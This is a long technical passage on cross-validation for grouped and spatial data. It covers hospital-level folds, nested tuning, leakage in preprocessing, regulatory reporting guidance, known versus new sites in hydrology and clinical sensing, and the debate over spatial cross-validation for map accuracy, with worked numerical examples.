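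Buffered leave-one-out did poorly at every buffer size, although many earlier studies recommend it. Part of the reason may be that Mahoney and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. With one test point per fold, each fold's value is the size of a single error, so averaging over the folds gives the mean absolute error. For normally distributed errors, this is about 20% lower than the root-mean-square error over all the points.

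The simulation has two limitations. It measured true error on unrelated landscapes, which favours designs that force the model to predict far from its training data. Its points also covered each landscape evenly, whereas real stations cluster near roads and towns.

The right distance depends on how far similarity extends. Researchers usually estimate this from a variogram, a plot of how much pairs of values differ against the distance between them. The curve rises and then levels off at a distance called the range. In the simulation the outcome had an average range of 0.25, and the best settings put the centre of the test area 0.25 to 0.41 from the nearest training data. Mahoney and colleagues note that others use the range of the features or of the model's errors instead, and that researchers still disagree about which to use.

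For areas such as counties, the researcher must also decide where to measure distances from. Hornung and colleagues suggest treating each area as a point at its centre. The software by Mahoney and colleagues measures between the edges, so adjacent areas are at distance zero. Measuring between edges is safer for large areas. Two neighbouring counties may have centres 60 km apart, so a 50 km buffer measured from the centres would keep one in the training data while testing on the other.

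### Balancing the outcome across folds

When records are independent, a researcher can give every fold the same share of positive cases. With whole hospitals this may be impossible. Suppose six hospitals have these patients:

| Hospital | Patients | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 150 |
| B | 300 | 30 |
| C | 200 | 100 |
| D | 200 | 20 |
| E | 100 | 50 |
| F | 100 | 10 |

Three equal folds would have 400 patients each, 120 of them positive. The only way to get folds of 400 is to pair C with D, and A and B each with either E or F. C and D together have exactly 120 positives. If A joins E and B joins F, the other two folds have 200 and 40 positives. If A joins F and B joins E, they have 160 and 80. A routine that uses only size scores both options the same and may return the worse one.

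Howard and colleagues solve the problem by optimisation and call the result preserved-site cross-validation. Let m(s,c) be 1 if site s is in fold c and 0 otherwise, let n(s,f) be the number of patients at site s in outcome class f, and let N(f) be the total in that class. With k folds, the method chooses the values of m that minimise

error = Σ over folds c and classes f of [Σₛ m(s,c)·n(s,f) − N(f)/k]²

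subject to the condition that each site is in exactly one fold. The expression in brackets is the number of patients by which a fold exceeds or falls short of its fair share of a class. Because the error is a sum of squares, this is a quadratic programming problem.

Folds with 160, 120 and 80 positives are 40 over the target of 120, on target and 40 under it. The negatives are off by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the total squared error is 4 × 40² = 6,400, compared with 4 × 80² = 25,600 for the other pairing. No assignment of these six hospitals has an error below 6,400, even with folds of unequal size, so optimisation reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

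Six hospitals can be assigned to three folds in only 3⁶ = 729 ways, so a computer can check them all. For the many hospitals in the tumour-slide archive, Howard and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program. In 32 of their 58 outcomes, the folds were as well balanced as those of an ordinary stratified split. Balance was worst when one hospital dominated. For one genetic marker in colorectal cancer, one fold contained more than three quarters of the patients because one organisation had supplied most of the samples with a known result. For an outcome measured as a quantity, Howard and colleagues suggest dividing it into quartiles and balancing the quartiles across folds.

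Balancing makes the folds comparable, but it also makes the test easier in one respect, because a fold that combines a hospital with 50% positives and one with 10% looks like the average of the dataset, while a new hospital will not. Researchers who want to know whether predicted risks are correct at a new hospital therefore still need separate results for each held-out hospital.

### Tuning inside the training sites

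Most models have settings to choose, such as tree depth or the set of features. If a researcher tries 20 settings and reports the best held-out score, that score is too high, because the researcher used the test sites to choose the setting. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings with a second cross-validation inside each training set.

The researcher first sets aside hospital A from the six. An inner loop then leaves out each of the other five in turn and records how well each setting predicts it. The researcher refits the setting with the best average on all five hospitals and scores it once on A, then repeats the whole process for each of the other hospitals. The chosen setting can differ from round to round. This is acceptable because the final score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of setting. To build the model for actual use, the researcher runs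 the inner procedure once more on all six hospitals.

Baygin and colleagues give the number of models to train in nested cross-validation as K_outer × (K_inner × settings + 1). With 6 outer folds, 5 inner folds and 20 settings, that is 6 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 606. They add that nested cross-validation has little benefit if the researcher has fixed every setting in advance and tests the model once on a large untouched dataset.

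The inner loop has to split by group too. In the site-offset example, suppose the only choice is whether to include the station number. With a random inner split, the model scores 0.80 with the number and 0.20 without it, so the researcher includes it, and the model then scores −0.40 in the outer test on new stations. With an inner split by station, the same two options score −0.40 and 0.20, so the researcher drops the number and the model scores 0.20 in the outer test. The outer test gives a valid estimate in both cases, but only the grouped inner loop leads to the better model.

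Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, tested nested cross-validation on 41,121 hospital visits. It gave less optimistic scores than tuning and scoring a model on the same folds. They checked the scores against a random fifth of visits to the same hospital, so the result concerns bias from tuning, not from shared sites.

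Stopping a neural network's training when its score peaks is also a form of tuning, so the final score must be measured on sites that were not used to decide when to stop. With only four hospitals, testing on one leaves three for the inner loop, and a choice based on three hospitals can easily be wrong.

### Preparing the data within each training set

Wilimitis and Walsh put the split after steps that treat each record by itself, such as converting units or turning a category into yes-or-no columns. Steps that learn from the data, such as filling in missing values, rescaling features and choosing features, belong after the split. The researcher fits each of these steps on the training folds and then applies it unchanged to the test fold.

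These steps differ in how much harm they do. Rescaling with the test records included barely changed AUC in the large survey of leakage types. Averages of the outcome are more dangerous. If a researcher replaces each hospital's name with its share of positive patients, calculated from all the data, and then tests on the fold that contains A and F, a model that outputs this share ranks all of A's patients above all of F's. A has 150 of the 160 positives and 150 of the 240 negatives, so by the formula for the site-only baseline, AUC is ½(1 + 0.94 − 0.63) = 0.66, even though the model should have had no information about either hospital. If the researcher calculates the averages from the training folds alone, A and F both receive the overall training average, and AUC is 0.5.

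Harmonisation estimates how one site's measurements differ in level and spread from the others' and removes the difference. It cannot do this for a site without data. If the researcher harmonises all sites together before splitting, the score applies only to new sites that can first supply a batch of records. That may be reasonable for a hospital that can send its archive, but not for one patient at a new clinic. Some methods also use the diagnosis, to preserve real differences between sick and healthy people. Harmonising the test site with such a method leaks test labels into the features.

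### Scoring each site or pooling the predictions

After cross-validation, every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on its site. The researcher can calculate one score per fold or site and average them, or pool all predictions and calculate a single score. (Wilimitis and Walsh use "pooling" differently, for averaging the folds' curves point by point.)

Pooling can distort AUC because it compares predictions from different models. Consider the balanced folds of the six hospitals and a model that has learned nothing, so that it gives every patient the share of positives in its training data:

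| Test fold | Positive in test fold | Positive in training data | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 160 of 400 | 200 of 800 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 120 of 400 | 240 of 800 | 0.30 |
| B and E | 80 of 400 | 280 of 800 | 0.35 |

Within each fold, everyone gets the same prediction, so the AUC is 0.5, as it should be. Pooling the predictions from all folds gives an AUC of 0.39, because the fold with the most positives has the lowest predictions. Holding out more positives lowers the average the model learns from the training data. Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds, as Howard and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

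A fold with several hospitals has the same problem as the mixed pneumonia test, because its AUC includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. Counting only pairs from the same hospital avoids this problem.

AUC is undefined at a site where no one had the disease, such as Bayview in the walking data, but the researcher can still report the share of people there whom the model wrongly flags. Leaving such sites out of the average without saying so changes the population it describes.

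When a model predicts a quantity, the equivalent problem arises at sites where the label hardly varies. Suppose a model's typical error is 2 °C at each of three stations, where temperatures have standard deviations of 10 °C, 2 °C and 1 °C. The R² values are then 0.96, 0 and −3, which average −0.68 although the model is equally accurate at all three stations. Reporting each station's error in degrees, along with the pooled R², prevents one station with little temperature variation from dominating the result.

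### What a few sites can show

Suppose a researcher holds out each of five hospitals in turn and gets AUCs of 0.90, 0.84, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.62. The mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.107.

One concerns the average AUC over all hospitals of this kind. Its 95% interval is

mean ± t·s/√n

where n is the number of hospitals and t is 2.78 for five values. This gives 0.78 ± 0.13, or about 0.65 to 0.91.

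The other concerns the next hospital, and the interval has to include the variation between hospitals:

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

This gives 0.78 ± 0.32, or about 0.46 to 1.10. The upper end is impossible because AUC cannot exceed 1, and the lower end is worse than chance. Repeating the calculation on the logarithm of AUC/(1 − AUC), which keeps the result between 0 and 1, gives about 0.36 to 0.96. With either method, results from five hospitals are not enough to predict whether the model will be excellent or useless at a sixth.

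Adding hospitals narrows the interval for the average far more than the interval for a new hospital. With 20 hospitals and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the average narrows to 0.73 to 0.83, but the interval for a new hospital still runs from about 0.55 to 1. The second interval stays wide because the hospitals really differ, and only a model that works more evenly across them would narrow it.

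Some of the spread among the five scores is due to chance. If each hospital had only 25 positive and 25 negative patients, an AUC of 0.78 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which would account for more than a third of the variance among the scores. Including more patients at each hospital would reduce the variation due to chance.

The formulas also treat the five scores as independent, but any two of the five models share three of their four training hospitals. Hornung and colleagues describe the variance of cross-validation scores as notoriously hard to estimate for this reason, so the intervals are rough guides. Repeating a grouped split with new random folds shows how much the result depends on the assignment to folds, but it does not solve this problem because it adds no new hospitals.

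### Official guidance

The main international text for medical devices is *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules. The fourth of the document's ten principles is that training and test data should be "appropriately independent of one another". Under this principle, developers should consider and address every potential source of dependence, including patients, sites and how the data were acquired.

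This wording is close to the 2021 version, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published with the Canadian and British regulators. The 2025 text adds that the extent of external validation should be proportionate to risk. The principle covers shared hospitals, but it does not prescribe a split, a minimum number of sites or a way of calculating the score.

A longer draft from April, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), adds some details. Manufacturers should plan for enough data to keep the test set independent, and the data should represent the relevant collection sites and equipment. Before wide use, they should check whether performance holds "beyond the training environment". The draft describes this check as validation on a dataset separate from the training data, but does not state that the dataset must come from other hospitals.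 A random tenth of the same hospitals' patients would be separate data, but testing on it would not show whether performance holds beyond those hospitals. The draft also states that it is neither regulation nor guidance.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced the 2015 version, is a 27-item checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. It covers what a paper reports, not how the study is done. According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), researchers should give the number and location of the centres, describe any harmonisation between data sources, and explain how and why they divided the data. They should also confirm that they filled in missing values separately for the training and test data. Filling gaps in the test data with its own averages would satisfy this wording, but that is impossible for a single new patient, so it is better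 to fit the imputation on the training data.

The expanded checklist mentions leakage between related records only for records from the same individual. Under a different item, researchers describe whether and how they handled differences in performance between hospitals. For data from several hospitals or countries, the checklist refers readers to a companion checklist, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023). A study that splits patients at random within the same hospitals can therefore comply with TRIPOD+AI, as long as the researchers describe the split. Readers then have to notice that the score supports only a known-site claim.

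## When should a model be allowed to know the location?

For a known-site claim, a model can legitimately use what it has learned about each place. Someone forecasting a river's flow has no reason to ignore years of readings from its gauge, the instrument that records flow, but a river without a gauge has no such readings. Researchers working with patient data and with maps have argued over how closely a test must resemble the model's eventual use.

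### Rivers with and without a gauge

In *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information*, Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 528 American river basins, each the area of land that drains to one point on a river. The network was an LSTM, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward. It used 270 days of weather to predict the river's average flow on the last day.

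To help the network tell basins apart, earlier researchers had added 27 physical attributes, such as the basin's size and the share of sand in its soil. Shalev and colleagues replaced these with an embedding of 20 numbers per basin, learned during training. The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is R² calculated separately for each basin:

| Information about the basin | Median efficiency | Mean efficiency | Basins at or below zero |
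|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.39 | 28 |
| 27 attributes | 0.73 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Learned vector | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2 |

The test covered ten other years at the same basins, so the scores are for a known-site claim, for which the vector is not a leak. Shalev and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the network already gets from nine years of daily records whatever it could learn from the attributes. The random numbers that replaced the covariates of the German wells had a similar effect.

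A basin without flow records has no learned vector, but its attributes are still available from maps. Shalev and colleagues therefore consider the two approaches complementary. They left open how many records a basin needs before its vector is useful.

More recent work tries to produce basin vectors that don't need a gauge. In *Basin2Vec*, Talha, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on monthly weather maps and landscape maps of 9,067 basins, without any flow data. The training gives similar vectors to the same basin in different years and to basins that overlap. It pushes the vectors of other basins apart, but less strongly if the basins are alike in size and shape. The network can then produce a vector for any basin that someone can outline on a map.

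Talha and colleagues gave these vectors to an LSTM and tested it on 671 basins. On later years at basins in the training data, the median efficiency was 0.782, compared with 0.747 for the physical attributes. On basins left out of training, it was 0.460, compared with 0.071 for the attributes and 0.132 for SatCLIP, the best of the other embeddings. Another method, which builds its vectors from flow records, scored 0.620 on later years. They had to exclude it from the test on new basins because it would have needed flow records from the held-out basins.

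The gap at new basins may depend on the training setup. An efficiency of 0.071 is barely better than guessing each basin's average flow, yet Shalev and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attributes were useful at ungauged basins. Much of the new method's advantage also depends on direct inputs for basin size and shape. When Talha and colleagues removed them, the efficiency at new basins fell from 0.460 to 0.064. The training also makes the vectors of overlapping basins similar, so a test meant to represent remote rivers should keep overlapping basins on the same side of the split.

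Information about a basin can also guide the choice of training data. For an ungauged basin, *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* (2026) trains on the basins most similar to it in attributes or AlphaEarth embeddings. Heudorfer and colleagues, however, concluded that a model's ability to work at new basins comes more from the weather inputs than from static landscape features.

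The choice between known and new sites also arises for camera traps, where Jeon and colleagues questioned whether testing on new cameras is right for most users. A reserve that keeps its cameras in place needs a test on later pictures from those cameras, while a company that sells software to other reserves needs a test on new cameras.

### Must a test keep people apart?

In medicine, the same dispute concerns people. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that a test of a diagnostic model must put all of a person's records on the same side of the split. Their premise is that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as data from future patients will. A diagnostic model will be used on new patients, so a random split, which rewards recognising people, gives too high a score.

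Their example has four people who each walk at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. If one of a person's records is in the test set and the other nine are in the training set, a model can match the speed exactly and is right every time. If all ten are in the test set, a model that treats slow walking as a sign of disease is wrong about the slower healthy person and the faster patient, so its accuracy is about 50%.

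Saeb and colleagues supported the argument with a simulation. Each feature was the sum of a disease effect, a personal offset, variation between records and a small constant. They trained random forests on half of the data and measured the true error on ten new simulated people. Splitting the data by person gave an error estimate close to the true error, while splitting it at random gave a much lower estimate. The gap between the two estimates narrowed but did not disappear as the number of people rose from 4 to 32.

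They also used real recordings from the phones of 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. Under a random split, the error in naming the activity was about 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. Under a split by person, it was 27% with two people and about 7% with thirty. Everyone did all six activities, so recognising the person did not reveal the activity. Under the random split, the model probably gained from having examples of how each person moves. In practice, only a phone that its owner has trained would have this advantage.

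They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, 28 of which had split the records at random. Among the 47 papers with a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% for random splits and 13.0% for splits that kept each person's records entirely in either the training set or the test set. The papers studied different problems, so this difference doesn't measure how much random splitting inflates accuracy, though it is in the expected direction. The two groups were cited about equally often, with a median of 9 citations for the random splits and 10.5 for the others.

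### Little's objection

Max Little, who reviewed the paper, disagreed in the exchange by Little and colleagues that appeared alongside it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A random split gives a sound estimate if the records are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Records can cluster by person and still meet this condition. Imagine a process that picks a person at random for each record and then draws a value from that person's own range. One person's records are alike, but no record depends on another.
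3. With such data, a split by person breaks the condition, because the training and test records now come from different distributions.
4. The model may also underfit for lack of examples, so the estimated error is too high.
5. Real data look like this. In a set of speech recordings, the distribution of one feature differed between every person and the rest, while successive records from the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06.

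The second step is weak. A process that keeps picking from the same people describes only further records from people already in the study. Little's conclusion is right for claims about those people, but it doesn't cover new patients, because the process has never picked them.

The correlation of 0.06 does not settle the matter either, because it measures whether successive records move together around one person's average. In the earlier worked example, the offsets had a variance of 60 and the noise a variance of 20. If we treat each site as a person and subtract f(x), two records from one person are uncorrelated around that person's average, but their correlation across the population is 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75 because they share an offset. A model tested on new people cannot have learned that offset.

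Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, expressed this formally. Let the label be y = f(X, Z) + e, where X is the inputs, Z is the person and e is noise. If the model will diagnose new people, the error has to be an average over possible values of Z, so each person's data should be in either the training set or the test set, but not both. If the model will follow a patient whose history it has, the error is conditional on Z, so that patient's earlier measurements should be in the training set and the later ones in the test set.

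Saeb's team similarly replied that if researchers recruit subjects at random from the target population, a person left out of training is, for practical purposes, no different from someone who never joined the study. They added that a random split is wrong even when the model will be used to follow known patients, because it lets the model use a patient's later records to predict earlier ones. They agreed that splitting by person can still be too lenient, since developers who keep adjusting a model after seeing its test scores gradually fit it to the test subjects.

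Little's fourth step describes a real problem in small studies, although the shuffled-label experiments of Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that underfitting cannot explain the whole gap. Little is also right that changing the split does not remove confounding. A model that diagnoses by age, as the ADHD network may have done, works just as well on people left out of training. Varoquaux describes a check for this kind of error. Older people move more in brain scanners, which blurs the images, so a team that predicted age from brain scans tested its model on a subset in which age and movement were unrelated. Training only on such a subset would have wasted data and produced a model easily misled by movement.

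### Is spatial cross-validation the right test for a map?

For maps, the choice of test can change the verdict on a whole study. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* cites a model of forest biomass in central Africa that had an R² of 0.53 or 0.14, depending on the test. A global map of nematodes, which are small soil worms, had an R² of 0.46 under a random split and 0.19 under a spatial one.

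Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, rejected the lower figures from spatial cross-validation as a measure of map quality. They define a map's accuracy as its error averaged over every cell. This average can be estimated from a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased however strongly neighbouring cells resemble each other. Some test cells will lie close to training points, but so do some cells of the map, and the sample contains near and distant cells in the right proportion. The random draw provides independence, so the test cells do not have to be far from the training points.

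On this view, spatial cross-validation tests models only in places far from the training data, where they do worse. Researchers have to remove nearby points to make the test independent, but the model must then predict in conditions that were absent from training and may not occur on the map either.

Wadoux and colleagues tested this on a rectangle of 928 by 1,642 km in the Amazon basin. They treated an existing map of forest biomass as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over all the one-kilometre cells. They selected 500 cells, trained a random forest on 28 covariates such as climate, relief and soil, and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs: a regular grid, random points and random clusters.

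Ordinary cross-validation with random folds was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random points. On clustered points it underestimated the error, because every test point was near training points but most of the map was not. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in all three designs, and buffered leave-one-out with a 350 km radius was the worse of the two. A separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates that varied little.

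A rough calculation shows why the 350 km buffer was so harsh. If n points fall at random in an area A, the nearest point to any place is on average about ½√(A/n) away. For 500 points in 1.52 million square kilometres, this is 28 km. The buffer made the model predict from points more than 12 times as far away as usual and, for a place in the middle of the area, removed about a quarter of the training data.

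The experiment is strong evidence against that radius for that map, but weaker evidence against spatial designs in general, since the right distance depends on where the samples and the map are. It also doesn't show how a model would do in a region outside the map, which is what others want to learn from a spatial test. Wadoux and colleagues object that the literature has never properly defined what it means to validate a model as distinct from a map. The distinction is clear enough for a hospital model or a camera-trap classifier, however, because its developers don't know in advance which places will use it.

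Probability sampling is also often impossible. Nobody can install weather stations at random points in Antarctica, and Meyer and Pebesma (*Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, 2022) doubt that anyone will ever collect a global random sample of soil organisms, for example. The existing data come mostly from Europe and North America and cluster around heavily studied areas.

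### Weighting clustered samples

The four authors of the Amazon study and a fifth researcher returned to the problem of clustered data a year later. de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, kept the random folds but gave each error a weight, w, equal to one divided by the density of samples around that point:

RMSE = √(Σ w·(y − ŷ)² / Σ w)

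RMSE is the root-mean-square error. Suppose 90% of the samples lie in 10% of the area, and the average squared error is 1 there and 4 elsewhere. The unweighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, while weighting by area gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. The RMSE is therefore 1.14 without weights and 1.92 with them. In the weighted figure, 10% of the samples represent 90% of the map.

de Bruin and colleagues tested the method on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with about 5,000 samples and five sampling designs. For evenly spread samples, both random folds and the weighted version came within 10% of the true score nearly every time. Spatial folds overestimated the error. The weighted version did better than either on moderately clustered samples, but a substantial bias remained when the clustering was strong.

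Wadoux's team found that spatial folds were the worst option in many cases, but the order reversed when the samples left most of the map uncovered. Random folds and weighting then gave strongly optimistic estimates, and spatial folds came closest to the truth, although they were still biased. For such maps, de Bruin and colleagues recommend collecting more samples or predicting a smaller area.

### Matching the distances

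Meyer and Pebesma accept parts of both positions. They agree that a random sample of the map needs no spatial correction. Without such a sample, they argue, test predictions should resemble those the model makes when it fills in the map. Nearest-neighbour distance matching applies this by comparing how far test points and map locations are from their closest training points.

In the original version, the researcher leaves out one point at a time and removes some of its neighbours from the training data. The removals continue until the distances between test and training points have the same distribution as those between the map's cells and the samples. This takes one model per point, which is slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, introduced a version with k folds, which works in these steps:

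1. For every cell of the map, measure the distance to the nearest sample. These are the distances the model will face in use.
2. For every sample, measure the distance to the nearest other sample, and test whether these distances are significantly shorter than those in step 1. If they aren't, use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the samples into q clusters by their coordinates. Repeat this for up to 100 values of q, from k up to the number of samples.
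4. For each q, combine the clusters into k folds. Clusters next to each other along the main axis of the data go into different folds.
5. For each set of folds, measure the distance from every sample to the nearest sample in another fold.
6. Choose the folds for which the distances in step 5 best match those in step 1.

The measure of the match is the Wasserstein statistic, W, the area between the two cumulative curves of distances. With equal numbers of distances on both sides, it is simply the average difference after sorting each list. Suppose four cells of a map lie 10, 20, 40 and 90 km from the nearest sample:

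| Folds | Distances from test to training data (km) | W (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5, 5, 10, 20 | 30 |
| Many small clusters | 10, 30, 40, 70 | 7.5 |
| A few large blocks | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 50 |

The method would choose the small clusters. Random folds make the test too easy, and the large blocks make it too hard.

The same reasoning applies to location identity. When daily station records are split at random, a test record's nearest training record usually comes from the same station, at distance zero. Almost every cell of a temperature map is some distance from a station, so the matching would favour folds that keep each station's records together. If the model will only predict at existing stations, the distance in use is also zero, and there is no reason to hold stations out.

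Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on a simulated variable for Spain and Portugal, with 100 samples in each of five patterns. It gave reasonably accurate scores for all five, whereas random folds failed on clustered samples. Scores were more accurate when the match was closer, and W explained at least 60% of the variation in the gap between estimated and true scores. With 4,000 clustered samples, the new version took 1.2 minutes and the original 4.8 days.

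The results were weaker in a second test, on biomass across Europe, where W explained only 28% of the variation and the method's estimates were too optimistic for strongly clustered samples. The method considers only distance on the ground, so it can miss a difference in climate or soil between the samples and the map. It also requires the user to know the prediction area in advance, and it can't create distances that the samples do not contain, so data from one valley cannot show how well a model predicts 1,000 km away.

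### The call for evaluation adapted to the prediction area

In May 2026, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* proposed grouping distance matching and similar methods into a new category, "prediction-domain adaptive evaluation". In it, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer argue that most maps fall between filling gaps among samples and predicting an entirely new region. They repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling designs: random points, points that miss some areas, clusters, and samples from a separate region.

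Random folds gave accurate estimates for the random points but were too optimistic for the other designs. Folds with matched distances gave reliable estimates in every design except the separate region, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. The estimates improved when the researchers scored the model only within its area of applicability, the part of the map where the inputs are no more unusual than those in cross-validation. Random folds make this area much smaller because each test point is so similar to the training data, so a high score from random folds can be correct for a small part of the map.

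*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, the 2026 proposal, agrees with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate and that every form of cross-validation is a substitute. They differ on how to design that substitute. Wadoux and colleagues saw no proper solution to the conflict between independence and extrapolation, whereas the proposal drops independence as a goal. The test should require extrapolation if the map does.

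Other methods leave the folds alone and change the weights of the test predictions. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, describe each prediction by the environmental conditions at its location and its distance from the training data. They create test predictions at many distances by removing the training points within a varying radius of each test point. They then choose weights so that each distance class and each environment class has the same share in the test as on the map. The method, called raking, comes from survey research, where pollsters adjust one characteristic at a time, such as age and then region, and repeat until all the shares are right.

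In simulations, the weights removed most or nearly all of the bias, as long as the test predictions covered the conditions on the map. For nitrogen dioxide in Germany, Brenning and Suesse found that ordinary cross-validation can overestimate the error, probably because monitors are concentrated where pollution is hard to predict. An unweighted score can therefore be biased in either direction.

An independent study supports the idea of a gradual scale. Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla (2024), in *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity*, train a classifier to tell the samples from random places on the map, using the same inputs as the prediction model. They convert its AUC into a percentage:

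dissimilarity = (AUC − 0.5) / 0.5 × 100%

An AUC of 0.6 gives a dissimilarity of 20%, and 0.95 gives 90%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, random folds were usually the most accurate below about 30%. As dissimilarity rose, spatial folds became better, and from 90% upwards no method was accurate. Their check takes minutes, but they used only random forests, so the thresholds may differ for other models.

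So far, public follow-up to the May proposal seems to have come from its proponents. In July, Nowosad (2026) summarised the proposal in *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* as a warning against assuming that a model can predict everywhere, that one kind of validation is correct, and that all test points count equally. Nowosad added that the approach is not yet a complete theory.

### Choosing the split and the variables

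Many models make predictions for both known and new sites, and the best choice of variables then depends on the proportion of each. In the worked example, the squared error with the station number is 20.4 at known sites and 140.4 at new ones, where the model applies an unrelated offset. Without the station number, it is 80 everywhere. If a fifth of the predictions are for new sites, the average error with the station number is 0.8 × 20.4 + 0.2 × 140.4 = 44.4, compared with 80 without it. The station number is worth including until about half of the predictions are for new sites. Using an offset at known sites and none at new ones lowers the average further, to 0.8 × 20.4 + 0.2 × 80 = 32.3.

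If the researcher had tested only on new stations, they would have dropped the station number. New and known stations therefore need separate scores, which the researcher can then combine in the proportions expected in use.

The table applies this reasoning to the common claims. "Site number" includes any learned vector that requires labelled records from the site.

| Claim | Split | Location variables the model may use |
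|---|---|---|
| Missing records at the same sites | Random records held out, or blocks of time as long as the real gaps | Site number, coordinates, static covariates, and other sites' readings for the missing day |
| Same sites, later | Earlier records for training, later ones for testing | Site number, coordinates, static covariates, and the site's past readings |
| New sites nearby | Whole sites held out, with distances matched to those in use; dates held out too if the model will forecast | Coordinates, static covariates and label-free embeddings available for every place; no site number |
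| New regions | Whole regions held out, at distances like those in use | Static covariates or embeddings that raise the score in held-out regions; no site number or coordinates |
| A mixture | A separate test for each kind of site, weighted by its share of the predictions | Site number at known sites, with a version of the model that works without it at new ones |

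## Can a model be stopped from relying on location?

Grouping the folds by location corrects the score but usually doesn't change the final model, because most researchers use cross-validation only for scoring and then fit the final model to all the records. Training a random forest does not penalise a split on longitude that helps only at the training sites. To change the model, a researcher has to change something that training uses, such as the inputs, the label, the mix of records or the loss function.

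### Choosing variables by their score in new places

The land-cover study near Marburg shows what changing a model's inputs can do. Meyer and colleagues drew polygons around known examples of ten kinds of land cover, such as beech forest, road and water, and trained a random forest on the roughly 185,000 one-metre pixels inside them. Eleven of the 16 inputs came from an aerial image, and the others were elevation, slope, slope direction, latitude and longitude. For the spatial folds, they divided the map into 20 blocks and kept each polygon in a single block.

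They scored the forest with kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 90% of the pixels are grassland, a model that labels 90% of pixels as grassland at random will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that is right 91% of the time then has a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

With all 16 inputs, kappa was above 0.99 under random folds and 0.55 under spatial folds. Meyer and colleagues then applied forward feature selection, which builds up the set of variables from nothing:

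1. Train a model on every possible pair of variables and score each by cross-validation. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs.
2. Keep the best pair.
3. Add each remaining variable in turn, score the larger sets, and keep the variable that improves the score most.
4. Repeat step 3 until no remaining variable improves the score.

With spatial folds, the procedure stopped at ten variables. By then it had compared 210 sets of variables on 20 folds each, which meant training about 4,200 random forests, so the method is slow.

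None of these steps refers to location. Whether the coordinates survive depends on the folds used for scoring:

| Selection method | Variables kept | Kappa, random folds | Kappa, spatial folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 | > 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Backward elimination, spatial folds | All 16 | > 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Forward selection, random folds | Latitude, longitude, elevation, slope direction | > 0.99 | 0.14 |
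| Forward selection, spatial folds | Nine from the image, and slope | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Under random folds, every polygon has pixels in both the training and test data, so the coordinates alone are almost enough to predict the land cover. Selecting predictors with those folds therefore discarded the image data, which made the model perform much worse in new blocks.

The gain from 0.55 to 0.56 is too small to count as an improvement, especially since the same blocks were used for both selection and scoring. The map changed far more, losing its straight boundaries and the water that the first model had placed in low-lying fields. The score probably changed less because it covers only the hand-drawn polygons, whereas the map covers every pixel. The map was judged only by comparing it by eye with the aerial image.

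Backward elimination failed although it also used spatial folds. It starts with all the variables, ranks them by their importance in the training data and drops the lowest-ranked ones. The folds determine only how many variables to keep. Longitude, latitude and elevation ranked highest, so the procedure would have had to remove every image variable before it reached them.

In a second task, the same researchers predicted leaf area, the number of layers of leaves above the ground, from satellite data at 11 clusters of points. Forward selection with spatial folds kept four satellite bands and lowered the typical error over all left-out clusters from 1.75 to 1.64. Selection with random folds raised it to 1.80.

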